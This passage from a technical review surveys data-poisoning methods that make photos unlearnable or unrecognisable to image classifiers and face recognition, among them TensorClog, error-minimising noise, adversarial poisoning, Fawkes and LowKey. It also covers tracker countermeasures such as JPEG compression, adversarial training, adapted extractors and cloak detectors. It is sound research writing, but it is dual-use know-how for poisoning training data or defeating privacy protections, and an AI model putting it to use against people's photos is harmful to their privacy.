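Two years later, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) compared a new method with TensorClog in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*. As far as they knew, TensorClog was still the only method of its kind shown to work on modern deep networks. They implemented its objective themselves and tested it on CIFAR-10 under different conditions. They allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, then trained a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from scratch on the altered pictures. For comparison, they also trained one on unaltered pictures and one on pictures with random noise that moved every pixel value by the maximum amount.

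The last two columns below follow from their accuracy figures:

| Training images | Accuracy on normal test images | Error | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.16% | 6.84% | none |
| Random noise | 90.52% | 9.48% | 39% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% | 15.76% | 130% |

TensorClog lowered the network's accuracy by about nine percentage points, while random noise of the same strength lowered it by nearly three. Calculating the noise therefore accounts for roughly six points of the drop.

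A second paper from the same group, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), repeats the results for TensorClog and noise but gives a higher accuracy for unaltered images, 94.56 per cent. The earlier 93.16 per cent is the better comparison, because Fowl and colleagues measured it with the same training procedure as those results. Using 94.56 per cent instead makes little difference, with a rise in error of 190 per cent.

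The retest's accuracy of 84.24 per cent does not refute the 2019 results. Part of the gap comes from how each group presented its numbers. The same accuracy can be stated as a 130 per cent rise in error, which sounds far worse for the tracker. Measured by the rise in error, the retest found about half the effect that Shen and colleagues had reported, or about two thirds with the higher baseline.

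A good explanation for the rest of the gap is that the two groups tested different kinds of training. As Fowl and colleagues point out, TensorClog was designed mainly for a known extractor that stays frozen, so the user only has to suppress the gradient of the new layer. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 parameters. When the tracker trains the whole network from random values, about 11 million parameters can change, and the pixel changes would have to suppress the gradients of all of them.

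The frozen extractor also relies on fixed features, which the user can exploit. If it recognises cats largely by the texture of their fur, a faint pattern that disturbs this texture may leave the new layer with little to learn from. But the cat is still plainly visible, so a network trained from scratch can learn to use the ears or outline instead, or to recognise the fur despite the pattern.

Of the five requirements, the user in the retest had the images and their labels and knew the architecture. The user also knew details such as the tracker's optimiser, but not the starting values. The tracker used no pretrained weights. So the retest was not a worst case for the user, and a tracker with an unfamiliar architecture might have lost even less accuracy.

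This test of TensorClog has limits. Fowl and colleagues used TensorClog as a baseline for their own method and replaced its original way of limiting visible change with a pixel limit, so the original program might have scored somewhat differently. It probably wouldn't have done much better, though, because its objective doesn't account for an extractor that keeps learning. Later methods did far more damage to networks trained from scratch, so the setting alone doesn't explain the weak result.

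### Misleading a tracker or discouraging one

The Fawkes paper cites TensorClog (reference 44) as a method that lowers a model's accuracy to discourage data collection, and gives it a success rate of only 50 per cent in protecting a user from recognition. Shan and colleagues don't say which experiment the figure comes from. It can't be the CIFAR-10 result, because that dataset has no classes for individual people, and a 272 per cent rise in error doesn't translate into a protection rate. It is best to treat the figure as the Fawkes team's own assessment of a competing approach, and not to compare it with the 95 or 100 per cent they reported for cloaks.

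Their main objection was the risk of alerting the tracker, whom they wanted "to mislead rather than frustrate". With TensorClog, the warning sign is the training loss, which engineers usually watch. They would be likely to notice a loss four times its normal level.

TensorClog is partly meant to be noticed, since nobody stops collecting data because of a problem they haven't seen. But a tracker who sees training stall has easier options than giving up. They will probably restart with new random values, raise the step size, or unfreeze the extractor and train all of it. These are ordinary fixes for a model that isn't learning, and the tracker might try them all before suspecting the images. Restarting makes the user's knowledge of the initial values useless, and unfreezing the extractor brings training closer to the conditions of the retest, in which the network reached 84 per cent.

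Whether the method discourages data collection also depends on how many people use it. Fowl and colleagues note that the poisoner in the experiments altered the entire training set. If only Alice alters her photos and the method works perfectly, they contribute nothing to training, as if the tracker had never found them. That might be all Alice wants, but it gives the tracker no reason to stop collecting other people's photos, because the model is no worse than it would have been without hers.

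A social media company is in a better position, since it could alter every picture that its users upload. Fowl and colleagues had this use in mind for their own method, and they describe a largely commercial motive, which is to keep competitors from training good models on the company's data. They argue that a loss of even a few percentage points can matter to competing companies. By that standard, the nine points in the retest might be useful, but they would be very little help to a person trying to avoid identification by a system that is still right 84 per cent of the time.

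TensorClog has a more basic problem with face recognition, which, as Fowl and colleagues note, mostly relies on nearest-neighbour lookup. A lookup never trains on Alice's photos, so there is no gradient for TensorClog to suppress. If the system uses cosine distance, even a drastically shortened feature vector matches as well as before, provided it still points the same way. With straight-line distance, the shortening could spoil a match by accident, since a vector cut from length 5 to length 1 lies 4 units from its old position. Fawkes deliberately moves the stored photo in feature space, so it at least has a way to work against a lookup.

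## Later methods for making images unlearnable, and ways of recovering them

In 2021, two research groups developed methods that did far more damage than TensorClog to networks trained from scratch. A network trained on images altered by these methods reaches a low loss and seems to have learnt its task, but fails on ordinary pictures. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave such images the name that most of the field now uses.

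### Two opposite ways to alter an image

Huang and colleagues add error-minimising noise, which makes each picture so easy to fit that the network has almost nothing to correct. In the earlier one-layer illustration, a photo that the layer already assigned to Alice with *p* = 0.98 had a gradient of only 0.1. Error-minimising noise creates this situation deliberately, before the network has learnt what Alice looks like. The objective is

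minimise over θ: Σ min_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255} *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)

Here θ stands for the parameters of a surrogate network *f*, and δ is the noise added to image *x* with label *y*. Both minimisations lower the same loss. The program alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the noise with θ fixed, until the surrogate classifies nearly every altered image correctly. The surrogate has to stay poorly trained on the images' real content. If it could already recognise cats, the loss on a cat image would be low without any noise, and adjusting the noise could barely lower it further.

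Each adjustment of the noise is a small step down the loss:

*x*′ ← clip(*x*′ − α · sign(∇ₓ*L*))

where α is the step size and "clip" brings any pixel value that has moved too far back within the budget. The noise can be different for every picture or shared by all pictures of a class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images got 19.93 per cent of normal test images right with separate noise and 16.42 per cent with shared noise, compared with about 95 per cent after training on unaltered images. Guessing would score 10 per cent.

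Fowl and colleagues step in the opposite direction. Their method, adversarial poisoning, takes a network that somebody has already trained on clean images, keeps its parameters θ* fixed, and looks for the noise that makes it most wrong:

maximise over δ: Σ *L*(*f*_θ*(*x* + δ), *y*)

A class-targeted version minimises *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *g*(*y*)), where *g* assigns each class a different, wrong class, so that every dog picture, for example, moves towards "cat". Huang and colleagues had tried noise that raises the loss and found that giving each picture its own noise didn't stop a model from learning. They used 20 steps per picture and Fowl and colleagues used 250, which seems to explain why their results differed.

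The dog pictures still look like dogs and keep the label "dog", but they contain faint patterns that networks associate with cats. A new network trained on them learns to associate these patterns with "dog", so it labels ordinary cat pictures "dog" as well. The mistakes are systematic, so accuracy can fall below the level of guessing. In one test, the network fitted 99.99 per cent of its altered training images but correctly classified only 6.16 per cent of the same images without the noise. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the labels with the wrong classes that the original network had assigned to the altered pictures, accuracy on normal images rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent. The altered pictures therefore contained plenty of useful information, but their original labels didn't match it. A tracker can't easily relabel the pictures this way, because doing so requires the network that made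 the noise.

Fowl and colleagues also compared several methods on CIFAR-10, with the same ResNet-18 design and a pixel limit of 8/255. They repeat the earlier retest's figure of 84.24 per cent for TensorClog, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list it at 48.07 per cent in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal test images |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% |
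| Gradient alignment, an earlier method by Fowl's group | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse, which trains a second network to produce the noise | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

The class-targeted version also worked on the full ImageNet collection, cutting accuracy from 66.56 to 1.45 per cent. The untargeted version cut it only to 36.63 per cent. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted version pushed the pictures towards too few of the 1,000 classes, so the planted patterns did little to distinguish the classes and the network did not learn to rely on them.

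Both groups also tested their noise on faces. Huang and colleagues altered the photos of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace collection, using a surrogate model trained on photos of 100 other people. The resulting classifier recognised the 50 in 16 per cent of their unaltered photos and everyone else in 86 per cent. Adversarial poisoning lowered the rate for protected people to 8 per cent.

### Why the noise works

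Noise that lowers the loss and noise that raises it can both ruin a network. Yu and colleagues found that both kinds act as a shortcut, a simple signal that predicts the label in the training images but is missing from ordinary pictures. They separated the noise from the pictures and gave it to a linear classifier, which can only compute weighted sums of the pixel values. The classifier fitted 100 per cent of the labels on error-minimising noise and class-targeted poisons, and 91.5 per cent on untargeted poisons, but only 49.9 per cent on real CIFAR-10 images.

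A signal this faint can be very reliable. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the noise shifts each of them by 8/255, up or down according to a fixed random pattern for cats and the opposite pattern for dogs. If we multiply each number in the picture by +1 or −1 according to the cat pattern and add up the results, the noise contributes about +96 for every cat and −96 for every dog. The picture itself contributes much less because most of its terms cancel. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, its contribution varies by only about 14 from picture to picture. The sum therefore separates cats from dogs almost perfectly, which no real feature of a cat can do. Once the network has learned this rule, its loss is low and its gradients are small, so training does little to make it learn about ears or fur.

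Yu and colleagues then skipped the optimisation. They drew random patterns that clustered by class, enlarged each random value into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and added these blocks to the pictures. This took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for either of the 2021 methods, and models trained on the altered pictures were only 13.54 per cent accurate. Accuracy stayed high when the random values were not enlarged into blocks. Training software usually shifts pictures by a few pixels at random, which probably scrambles a fine pattern but leaves most of a large block in place.

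A shortcut doesn't have to be linear. Autoregressive noise, introduced in 2022, computes the noise at each pixel from its neighbours by a fixed rule, with a different rule for each class. An image network can learn such a rule with its small filters, but a linear classifier can't. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that a linear classifier fitted 48.75 per cent of pictures with this noise, about the same as the 48.04 per cent for unaltered ones. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on such pictures reached an accuracy of only 17.57 per cent in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026).

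Liu and colleagues also tested the shortcut directly by adding noise from randomly chosen training images to ordinary test pictures. The network trained on autoregressive noise gave the class of the noise, not the picture, 99.52 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that it relied on the noise rather than the object. The figure was only about 18 per cent for a variant of error-minimising noise built to withstand adversarial training, so the simple shortcut explanation doesn't cover every method.

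Two recent papers offer broader explanations of why unlearnable images work. Liu and colleagues argue that these images make a deep network behave more like a linear one, and their method based on this idea uses a linear classifier to compute the noise in about 40 seconds. Their evidence for the general claim is indirect. Networks trained partly on altered images are easier to fool with small changes, but this could have other causes. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) attributes the damage to a loss of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Neither account conflicts with the shortcut explanation, which is still the most useful for predicting how to remove the noise.

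CUDA, a convolution-based method published in 2023, shows the importance of the perturbation budget. It filters all pictures of a class with the same small kernel, rather like giving each class its own slight blur. The original version does not limit pixel changes. When Liu and colleagues limited them to 8/255, the trained network still reached 87.45 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.45 per cent for unaltered images.

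Unlike with TensorClog, the tracker can't detect these methods from the training loss. Engineers normally also test a model on images held back from training, but if those come from the same altered collection, they contain the same shortcuts and the model will probably pass. The tracker needs some unaltered images to discover the problem this way.

### Detecting and removing the noise

The linear classifier can also detect altered pictures, and it takes little computation. Yu and colleagues ran it on the noise alone, which a tracker doesn't have, but Hapuarachchi and Xiong showed that it also works on the altered pictures. It fitted 99.98 per cent of the labels on pictures with error-minimising noise and 76.12 per cent on pictures with adversarial poisons. A tracker who knows that real photos give about 48 per cent would notice both kinds of alteration, but the test doesn't detect autoregressive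 noise.

Their review centres on the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), published in 2021. NTGA predicts the result of training with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, so the user can work on the bilevel problem without retraining a network for each change. But its noise is almost perfectly linear, at 99.79 per cent on the same test. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe an experiment in which another group found the noise with a linear model and subtracted it from the pictures, raising accuracy from 40.78 to 82.21 per cent.

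Adversarial training, which made Fawkes's surrogate model more robust, also helps the tracker learn from protected images, and it works on most kinds of noise. If the noise is at most 8/255 and training covers all changes up to 8/255, the network must classify the clean original of each picture correctly, along with the other versions. Training on a smaller range of changes is often enough in practice, because it already makes the shortcut unreliable.

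With this defence, Fowl and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network trained on class-targeted poisons from 7.25 to 83.01 per cent. This is still more than 11 points below normal training on clean images, but most of the gap comes from the defence, which lowers accuracy even on clean images. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained one network on clean images and another on images with their own noise added, covering changes of up to 4/255. The networks reached 86.41 and 83.36 per cent, so the noise lowered accuracy by only about three points.

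Adversarial training can lower accuracy much more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13 to 47.91 per cent when trained this way, even on clean data. The method also needs more computation, roughly eight times the usual amount if the program takes seven gradient steps to find the worst change to each batch.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed noise for a tracker who uses this defence. They add a third level to the error-minimising objective:

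minimise over θ: Σ min_δ max_ρ *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ + ρ), *y*)

Here ρ is the worst small change that adversarial training could make, and the noise δ has to keep the loss low despite it. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, this noise limited an adversarially trained network to 51.09 per cent accuracy. One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel in each picture, limited it to 12.20 per cent. That pixel can change by far more than 4/255, and adversarial training doesn't cover changes that large.

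Simpler defences edit the pictures before training. Greyscale conversion merges the three colour values at each pixel, so noise that raises red and lowers blue can cancel out. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise. The next table combines Liu and colleagues' tests (first three columns of results), Hapuarachchi and Xiong's adversarial training with changes of up to 4/255, and Dang, Sura and Xiong's tests of a defence called UEraser, from *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026). All figures are percentage accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images. The networks and training settings differ, so only figures in the same column, or within the first three columns, are directly comparable.

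| Noise in the training images | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG, quality 10 | Adversarial training | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45 | 88.84 | 83.90 | about 85 | 91.93 |
| Error-minimising | 24.82 | 89.15 | 80.94 | 72.41 | 83.88 |
| Robust error-minimising | 23.24 | 69.35 | 82.79 | 51.09 | not tested |
| Adversarial poisoning | 19.11 | 19.38 | 83.14 | 85.11 | 88.39 |
| NTGA | 30.22 | 70.55 | 74.64 | 83.41 | 90.21 |
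| Autoregressive | 17.57 | 38.38 | 83.35 | 79.94 | 89.36 |

Converting images to greyscale removes the whole effect of error-minimising noise and lowers accuracy on clean images by less than three points. It does nothing against adversarial poisoning, whose patterns evidently don't depend on colour. Strong JPEG compression works against every method in the table but lowers accuracy on clean images by about seven and a half points. Gentler compression is often enough. At quality 30, the network trained on images with autoregressive noise reached 87.64 per cent accuracy, the same as one trained on clean images compressed to that level. Fu and colleagues' noise, which took Liu and colleagues 15 hours of GPU time to generate, lost most of its effect at quality 80, where few people would notice any change to the picture.

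UEraser relies on data augmentation, the random editing of training pictures. Early in training, it makes several heavily distorted versions of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss. A version in which the shortcut still works has a low loss, so this rule favours versions in which the distortion has destroyed the shortcut. In tests by Dang and colleagues, UEraser recovered accuracies of between 83.88 and 90.21 per cent on six kinds of noise. The main drawback is longer training. UEraser took 200 passes through the data where, by their account, 30 had been enough, and the first 50 involved processing several versions of each picture. On clean images, its accuracy was three or four points lower than that of gentler augmentation.

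Dang and colleagues tried to improve on this with a program that learns which distortions to use. It reached 80.0 per cent on error-minimising noise, which it had trained on, but only 22.10 per cent on autoregressive noise. UEraser's fixed mixture did better on all six. This helps a tracker, who usually won't know which method produced the noise.

The most elaborate defences use a second network to restore the pictures. AVATAR adds random noise to mask the calculated pattern, then recovers a clean-looking picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. D-VAE separates the noise from the content by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. According to Hapuarachchi and Xiong, AVATAR beat common augmentations such as mixing two pictures together, and D-VAE's developers reported better results than AVATAR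 on NTGA. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, point out that such methods need complex models and a lot of extra data. These requirements are a serious obstacle for a small tracker, but public image generators are making them easier to meet each year.

Several groups have reproduced the damage that the 2021 papers reported for ordinary training from scratch. However, Fowl and colleagues' finding that popular defences other than adversarial training fail has not held up. They tried blurring, random noise and common augmentations, and the best of these restored accuracy to less than 16 per cent, whereas JPEG compression alone now restores it to more than 80 per cent.

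### Pretrained networks

So far, the tracker has trained a network from random starting values, but many trackers start with a pretrained one. TensorClog needed the tracker to use a known feature extractor and keep it frozen. The later methods have the opposite limitation, because they work best when the tracker trains from scratch.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained all its layers further on CIFAR-10. It reached 84.10 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 61.82 per cent with error-minimising noise, compared with 16.42 per cent when a network was trained on the noisy images from random starting values. A pretrained network already responds to features such as fur and ears, so it can use them from the first step, and the noise has much less of an advantage as a shortcut. When Li and colleagues replaced the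 pretrained layers one by one with random ones, the noise gradually regained its effect.

Wang and colleagues found that the early layers matter most. With autoregressive noise, a network reached 79.27 per cent accuracy when its first two blocks of layers were pretrained and frozen, but 12.41 per cent when the last two were frozen instead. Early layers detect edges and textures, and if they can't change, they can't learn to detect the noise.

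The ranking of methods also changes. Hapuarachchi and Xiong took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it further on eight kinds of altered images. Adversarial poisoning, the strongest method in the 2021 comparison, was the weakest, and the network still reached 76.56 per cent accuracy. Error-minimising noise was the strongest, reducing accuracy to 30.76 per cent. Li and colleagues measured 57.54 per cent for error-minimising noise on the same network design, so the figures depend heavily on the training settings. But both groups found much less protection than had been measured in the older tests.

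Newer architectures seem even harder to mislead. Li and colleagues report that some pretrained vision transformers, which compare patches across the whole picture, kept over 90 per cent accuracy on one kind of unlearnable CIFAR-10. Training without labels is another way around the noise, because a shortcut from noise to label is of little use when there are no labels to predict. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite work in which error-minimising noise, adversarial poisoning and NTGA all failed against contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different views of the same picture.

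Li and colleagues' own method, BAIT, is the best defence so far against training that starts from a pretrained model. It computes one noise pattern per class and tests each on pictures of other classes. The cat pattern, for example, has to make a pretrained surrogate model classify a picture of a lorry as a cat. Noise that can override the features of a real lorry should also override what the network learned about cats during pretraining. BAIT held the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40 per cent, and to 27.48 per cent after JPEG compression at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08 per cent, only about six points below that for clean images compressed in the same way. Li and colleagues object that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but a tracker who wants a working model may not care.

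Some researchers want a guarantee instead of this contest between noise and defences. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang et al., 2025) derives a certified upper limit on the accuracy that a network can reach after training on the altered images. It uses parametric smoothing, which studies how accuracy changes when random noise is added to a network's parameters. The guarantee is much narrower than the word "provably" suggests, because it covers only networks whose parameters are close to those of the surrogate. It may not hold if a tracker compresses the images first or starts from a different pretrained network.

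Face search is harder to disrupt than any of these classifiers, because the tracker mainly needs a good extractor. When Huang and colleagues protected 50 people in WebFace, the classifier rarely identified them, but its feature extractor could still match ordinary photos of the same person fairly well, because its training data also included 10,525 other people. To break the extractor, they had to alter every photo in the collection, which a person who alters only their own photos can't do. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the system rates a matching pair of photos as more alike than a non-matching pair, then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

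## How cloaks fare against unknown models and trackers who adapt

JPEG compression recovers most of the accuracy lost to unlearnable images, but it helped trackers little in the 2020 tests of Fawkes. Shan and colleagues tried it and several other countermeasures on a model that recognised people from FaceScrub. They assumed the tracker knew exactly which feature extractor the user had used to compute the cloaks, which most trackers would not know.

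A tracker's simplest countermeasure is to edit the photos before training. Random rotations, shifts and zooms left protection at 100 per cent. Blurring left it above 98 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy on other people by up to 18 per cent. Random noise also made the model worse at recognising everyone else without exposing the user. Compression reduced protection, but it reduced normal accuracy by more. A cloak computed on a sturdy surrogate probably changes fairly large features of the face, and an edit strong enough to erase those changes also erases what the model needs to tell people apart.

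Shan and colleagues also looked for ways to spot cloaked users. Outlier detection, a standard test for poisoned data, searches for a few odd images among many normal ones with the same label. It fails here because all of Alice's photos are cloaked, which leaves no normal ones for comparison. But a tracker who also has photos of Erik, the person her cloaks imitate, may notice that her photos lie unusually close to his. In tests, the gap was three standard deviations smaller than the average gap between two people. The researchers hid this sign by stopping the search for each cloak when a fifth of the distance to the target remained, and protection stayed at 100 per cent.

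Clustering can reveal Alice if the tracker also has some of her uncloaked photos. The tracker splits each person's feature vectors into two groups and measures the distance between the groups' centres. For most people the distance is small, because all the photos show the same face. Alice's uncloaked and cloaked photos form separate groups, and their centres were three standard deviations further apart than average. Choosing a target at an average distance from Alice, instead of the maximum, reduced the gap to within one standard deviation of the average. This worked equally well in models that covered more than 30 people.

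The most effective countermeasure was a more robust tracker model. When the tracker's extractor had gone through 20 rounds of adversarial training and the user's through three, the protection rate fell to 64 per cent. It returned to 100 per cent once the user accepted more visible changes, with a DSSIM above 0.01. The two stronger settings of the later public release both exceed 0.01.

None of these tests covered the most obvious way for a tracker to adapt, which is to download Fawkes, cloak some photos and train a model on them.

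### LowKey and the use of several extractors

LowKey, the rival tool from early 2021, takes a different approach to unknown models. Fawkes originally used one surrogate and made it sturdier. Cherepanova and colleagues used four ordinary ones, combining two network designs with two ways of training a face extractor, and looked for changes that move the photo on all four at once. Leaving out a scaling factor, LowKey looks for the altered photo *x*′ that makes this sum as large as possible:

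Σᵢ [ ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*′))‖² + ‖*f*ᵢ(*A*(*x*)) − *f*ᵢ(*A*(*G*(*x*′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(*x*, *x*′)

*A* is the process of finding the face, straightening it and shrinking it to 112 by 112 pixels, as a real system would do first. *G* is a slight blur. LPIPS measures visible change by comparing the two pictures in the feature space of a general image network, and α sets its weight. The method uses no target person and no fixed perturbation budget.

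The earlier example with four pixels shows why several extractors help. One extractor responds to the pixels at rates of +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the other at +1, −1, +1 and +1. If the program maximizes the sum of the shifts on both, it leaves the fourth pixel unchanged, because changing it gains as much on one extractor as it loses on the other. Changing the first three by 0.03 each shifts the photo by 0.09 on both extractors. A cloak computed on the first alone would shift it by 0.12 there but only 0.06 on the second.

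Cherepanova and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They altered the photos of 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub and checked whether the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches to a new photo. Changes computed on a single 50-layer extractor reduced this to 0.4 per cent on that extractor, but another still listed the right person 53 per cent of the time. With all four surrogates, the rate was at most 5.5 per cent on any of eight extractors. That is a friendly test, since four of the eight were the surrogates themselves and all eight had learnt from the same photo collection. The results on commercial services are better evidence:

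| Stored photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, top 50 | Azure, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The figures are the shares of new photos that the service identified correctly in early 2021. Fawkes lowered the share for which Amazon's closest match was correct by 16 percentage points, but hardly changed how often the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches.

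The blur term guards against a tracker who blurs photos before matching them. When Cherepanova and colleagues blurred the altered photos, their extractors identified 13 to 23 per cent of people if the alterations had been computed without this term, and at most 1 per cent if they had been computed with it. JPEG compression made little difference, raising Amazon's top-50 rate from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent.

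LowKey did much worse on full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Amazon still listed the right person among its top 50 matches for 32.5 per cent of new photos, even with the strongest alterations. The figure fell to 19 per cent when the new photos were small, like those from a cheap security camera, and to 11 per cent when each person had only five stored photos instead of about 17, since every stored photo is another chance of a match. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that commercial systems' unknown steps for detecting, aligning and resizing faces disturb large photos more. They also warn that specially built robust systems might get around LowKey.

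### A tracker who trains on the tool's output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a facial recognition system that adapts to cloaking in 2021, and it was not difficult. A tracker only needs to be able to run a cloaking tool, not to know how it works. Fawkes is free to download, and LowKey typically processes an image in about 30 seconds, according to its website.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 FaceScrub photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 70 per cent of each person's photos as already online and the other 30 per cent as new pictures. In each run, they chose one person as the user and altered all of that person's online photos, but none of the other 529 people's. The tracker identified each new picture by finding its nearest neighbour among the online ones. They repeated this with 20 different users and averaged the results.

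The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary extractor trained on WebFace. The system failed to identify protected users in 55 to 77 per cent of new pictures, depending on the tool, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected users. The first public version of Fawkes had an advantage in this test because it had used the same extractor as its surrogate.

To adapt, the tracker then took the photos of half the people in FaceScrub and ran many of them through both versions of Fawkes and through LowKey. This produced pairs of altered and unaltered photos labeled with the same name. The tracker added a layer to the WebFace extractor with one output for each of these 265 people, trained the whole network to give both photos in a pair the right name, and then removed the layer and kept the extractor. Training took only 500 steps of 32 photos each, or 16,000 photos in all, which is a tiny number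 for face recognition.

After this, the system made no more errors on protected users than on anyone else. None of the users in the test were among the 265, so the extractor had not memorised their faces. It also worked on PubFig, a collection it had never trained on.

In the earlier two-number example, the cloak moved Alice's stored photos to about (6, 5), so a camera picture of her at (0.3, 0.2) matched Ben, at (2, 1). An extractor trained to ignore cloaks might put her stored photos at (0.8, 0.6) instead. The camera picture is then 0.64 from her stored photos and 1.88 from Ben's, so the system identifies her.

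This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the alterations keep changing to exploit the network's current weaknesses. Alice's cloak is fixed once she posts the photo, so the tracker only has to handle the patterns that a few known tools produce. That probably explains why a more robust model reduced protection only to 64 per cent in the 2020 test, while this much shorter training removed it.

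A tracker who doesn't want to replace a very accurate extractor with a slightly worse one to catch a few cloak users can run both. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues paired their adapted extractor with MagFace, which identified 96.6 per cent of ordinary photos on its own. The system used the adapted extractor only when MagFace found no close match, which happened for fewer than 2 per cent of unaltered photos. It kept MagFace's accuracy on ordinary photos and still identified protected users. This works because Fawkes and LowKey tend to shift a photo's features away from everybody's face, so MagFace finds no close match for a camera picture of the user and the system switches to the adapted extractor.

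A user could respond by altering their photos so that MagFace confidently matches them to another real person and returns the wrong name. The two people would have to cooperate, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the tracker can defeat this approach too. A more promising idea is a tool that uses a secret random setting for each user, so that training on one person's cloaks doesn't help the tracker defeat another's. They say that how to design such a tool is an open problem, and that it could still fail against extractors released later.

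They also list several limits of their experiments. FaceScrub is cleaner than real photo collections, and only one person at a time used a tool, both of which may have made the tracker's job easier. With many users, a tracker would have to handle more altered photos but could also learn from more of them. Counting only the closest match helped the user, as did using faces that were already cropped and aligned, which meant the alterations did not have to survive an unknown system's processing.

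### Detecting cloaked photos

A tracker can also try to recognise altered photos and discard them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a small image network, to tell altered from unaltered photos of 25 people. When tested on photos of 20 other people, it flagged 99.8 per cent of the altered photos (recall), and 99.8 per cent of the photos it flagged were altered (precision). These figures were the same for LowKey and for Fawkes at its high setting. At the low Fawkes setting, which makes fainter changes, recall was still 98.4 per cent.

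Shan and colleagues had looked for cloaked users in feature space, where a careful choice of target could hide them. This detector uses the pixels instead, and the cloak's pattern is still there even when the target is well chosen.

Detectors partly work on tools they weren't trained on. One that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained only on Fawkes photos correctly classified 99.4 per cent of LowKey photos and their originals. A detector trained on LowKey caught only 43.9 per cent of Fawkes photos, though it raised no false alarms. But it nearly always gave altered photos higher scores than unaltered ones. Its area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a photo altered, was 98.3 per cent. A tracker with a few Fawkes examples could therefore lower the threshold and catch most Fawkes photos.

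Half the photos in these tests were altered, but very few photos on the web are. With a precision and recall of 99.8 per cent on an even mixture, the detector wrongly flags about 0.2 per cent of normal photos. If 1,000 photos in a million were cloaked, it would catch 998 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 normal ones, so about two thirds of the photos it flagged would be normal.

Losing 2,000 photos in a million barely matters to a tracker who wants to clean up a database. Flagging matters more if the police treat it as a reason to look at someone more closely, a risk that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise. Most of the people who attracted attention this way would never have used a cloaking tool.

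### Oriole: cloaking the query too

*Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents another way to defeat Fawkes, which is to leave the cloak in place and make the new picture match it. The tracker needs some uncloaked photos of Alice. They run each one through Fawkes once for each of 20 targets and train a model on the results, all labelled "Alice". The model links her name to 20 regions of feature space, which should include the one that Fawkes would choose for her. When a street camera photographs Alice, the tracker cloaks that picture too, so that it lands in one of these regions.

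Chen and colleagues tested this with a DSSIM budget of 0.008, using 50 photos of a user for training and 50 for testing:

| Tracker's training photos and network | No protection | Fawkes | Fawkes against Oriole |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace, Inception | 97.3% | 11.1% | 76.3% |
| WebFace, DenseNet | 98.2% | 21.4% | 75.3% |
| VGGFace2, Inception | 97.6% | 12.0% | 87.5% |
| VGGFace2, DenseNet | 96.4% | 11.7% | 71.4% |

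The figures measure recognition accuracy, so Oriole restored most but not all of the accuracy that Fawkes had removed. Using more than 20 targets brought no further gain.

Oriole is weaker evidence against Fawkes than the adapted extractor, which needs no photos of Alice except the cloaked ones. A tracker with 50 uncloaked, labelled photos of Alice could train on those instead of using Oriole, and even a small share of clean photos greatly weakens Fawkes. Oriole also relies on covering the likely targets, but later releases of Fawkes use no target by default, so Oriole's results may not apply to them.

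### What cloaks do to the picture

Chen and colleagues also questioned whether people would want to post cloaked photos. They collected 54 photos of more than three million pixels each, at least 300 times as many as in their PubFig pictures, and cloaked them with the settings from the Fawkes paper. The changes were hard to see on small pictures but obvious on the large ones. Cloaking left one boy's face with wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots.

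This is probably because extractors work on small pictures. If a face is 900 pixels wide and the extractor shrinks it to 224, about 16 original pixels become one. Finer changes mostly average out, so a cloak that still affects the extractor has to consist of coarser patches, which look like blotches rather than camera grain. A DSSIM of 0.007 can therefore look very different on a phone photo than on the small research images for which Shan and colleagues chose it.

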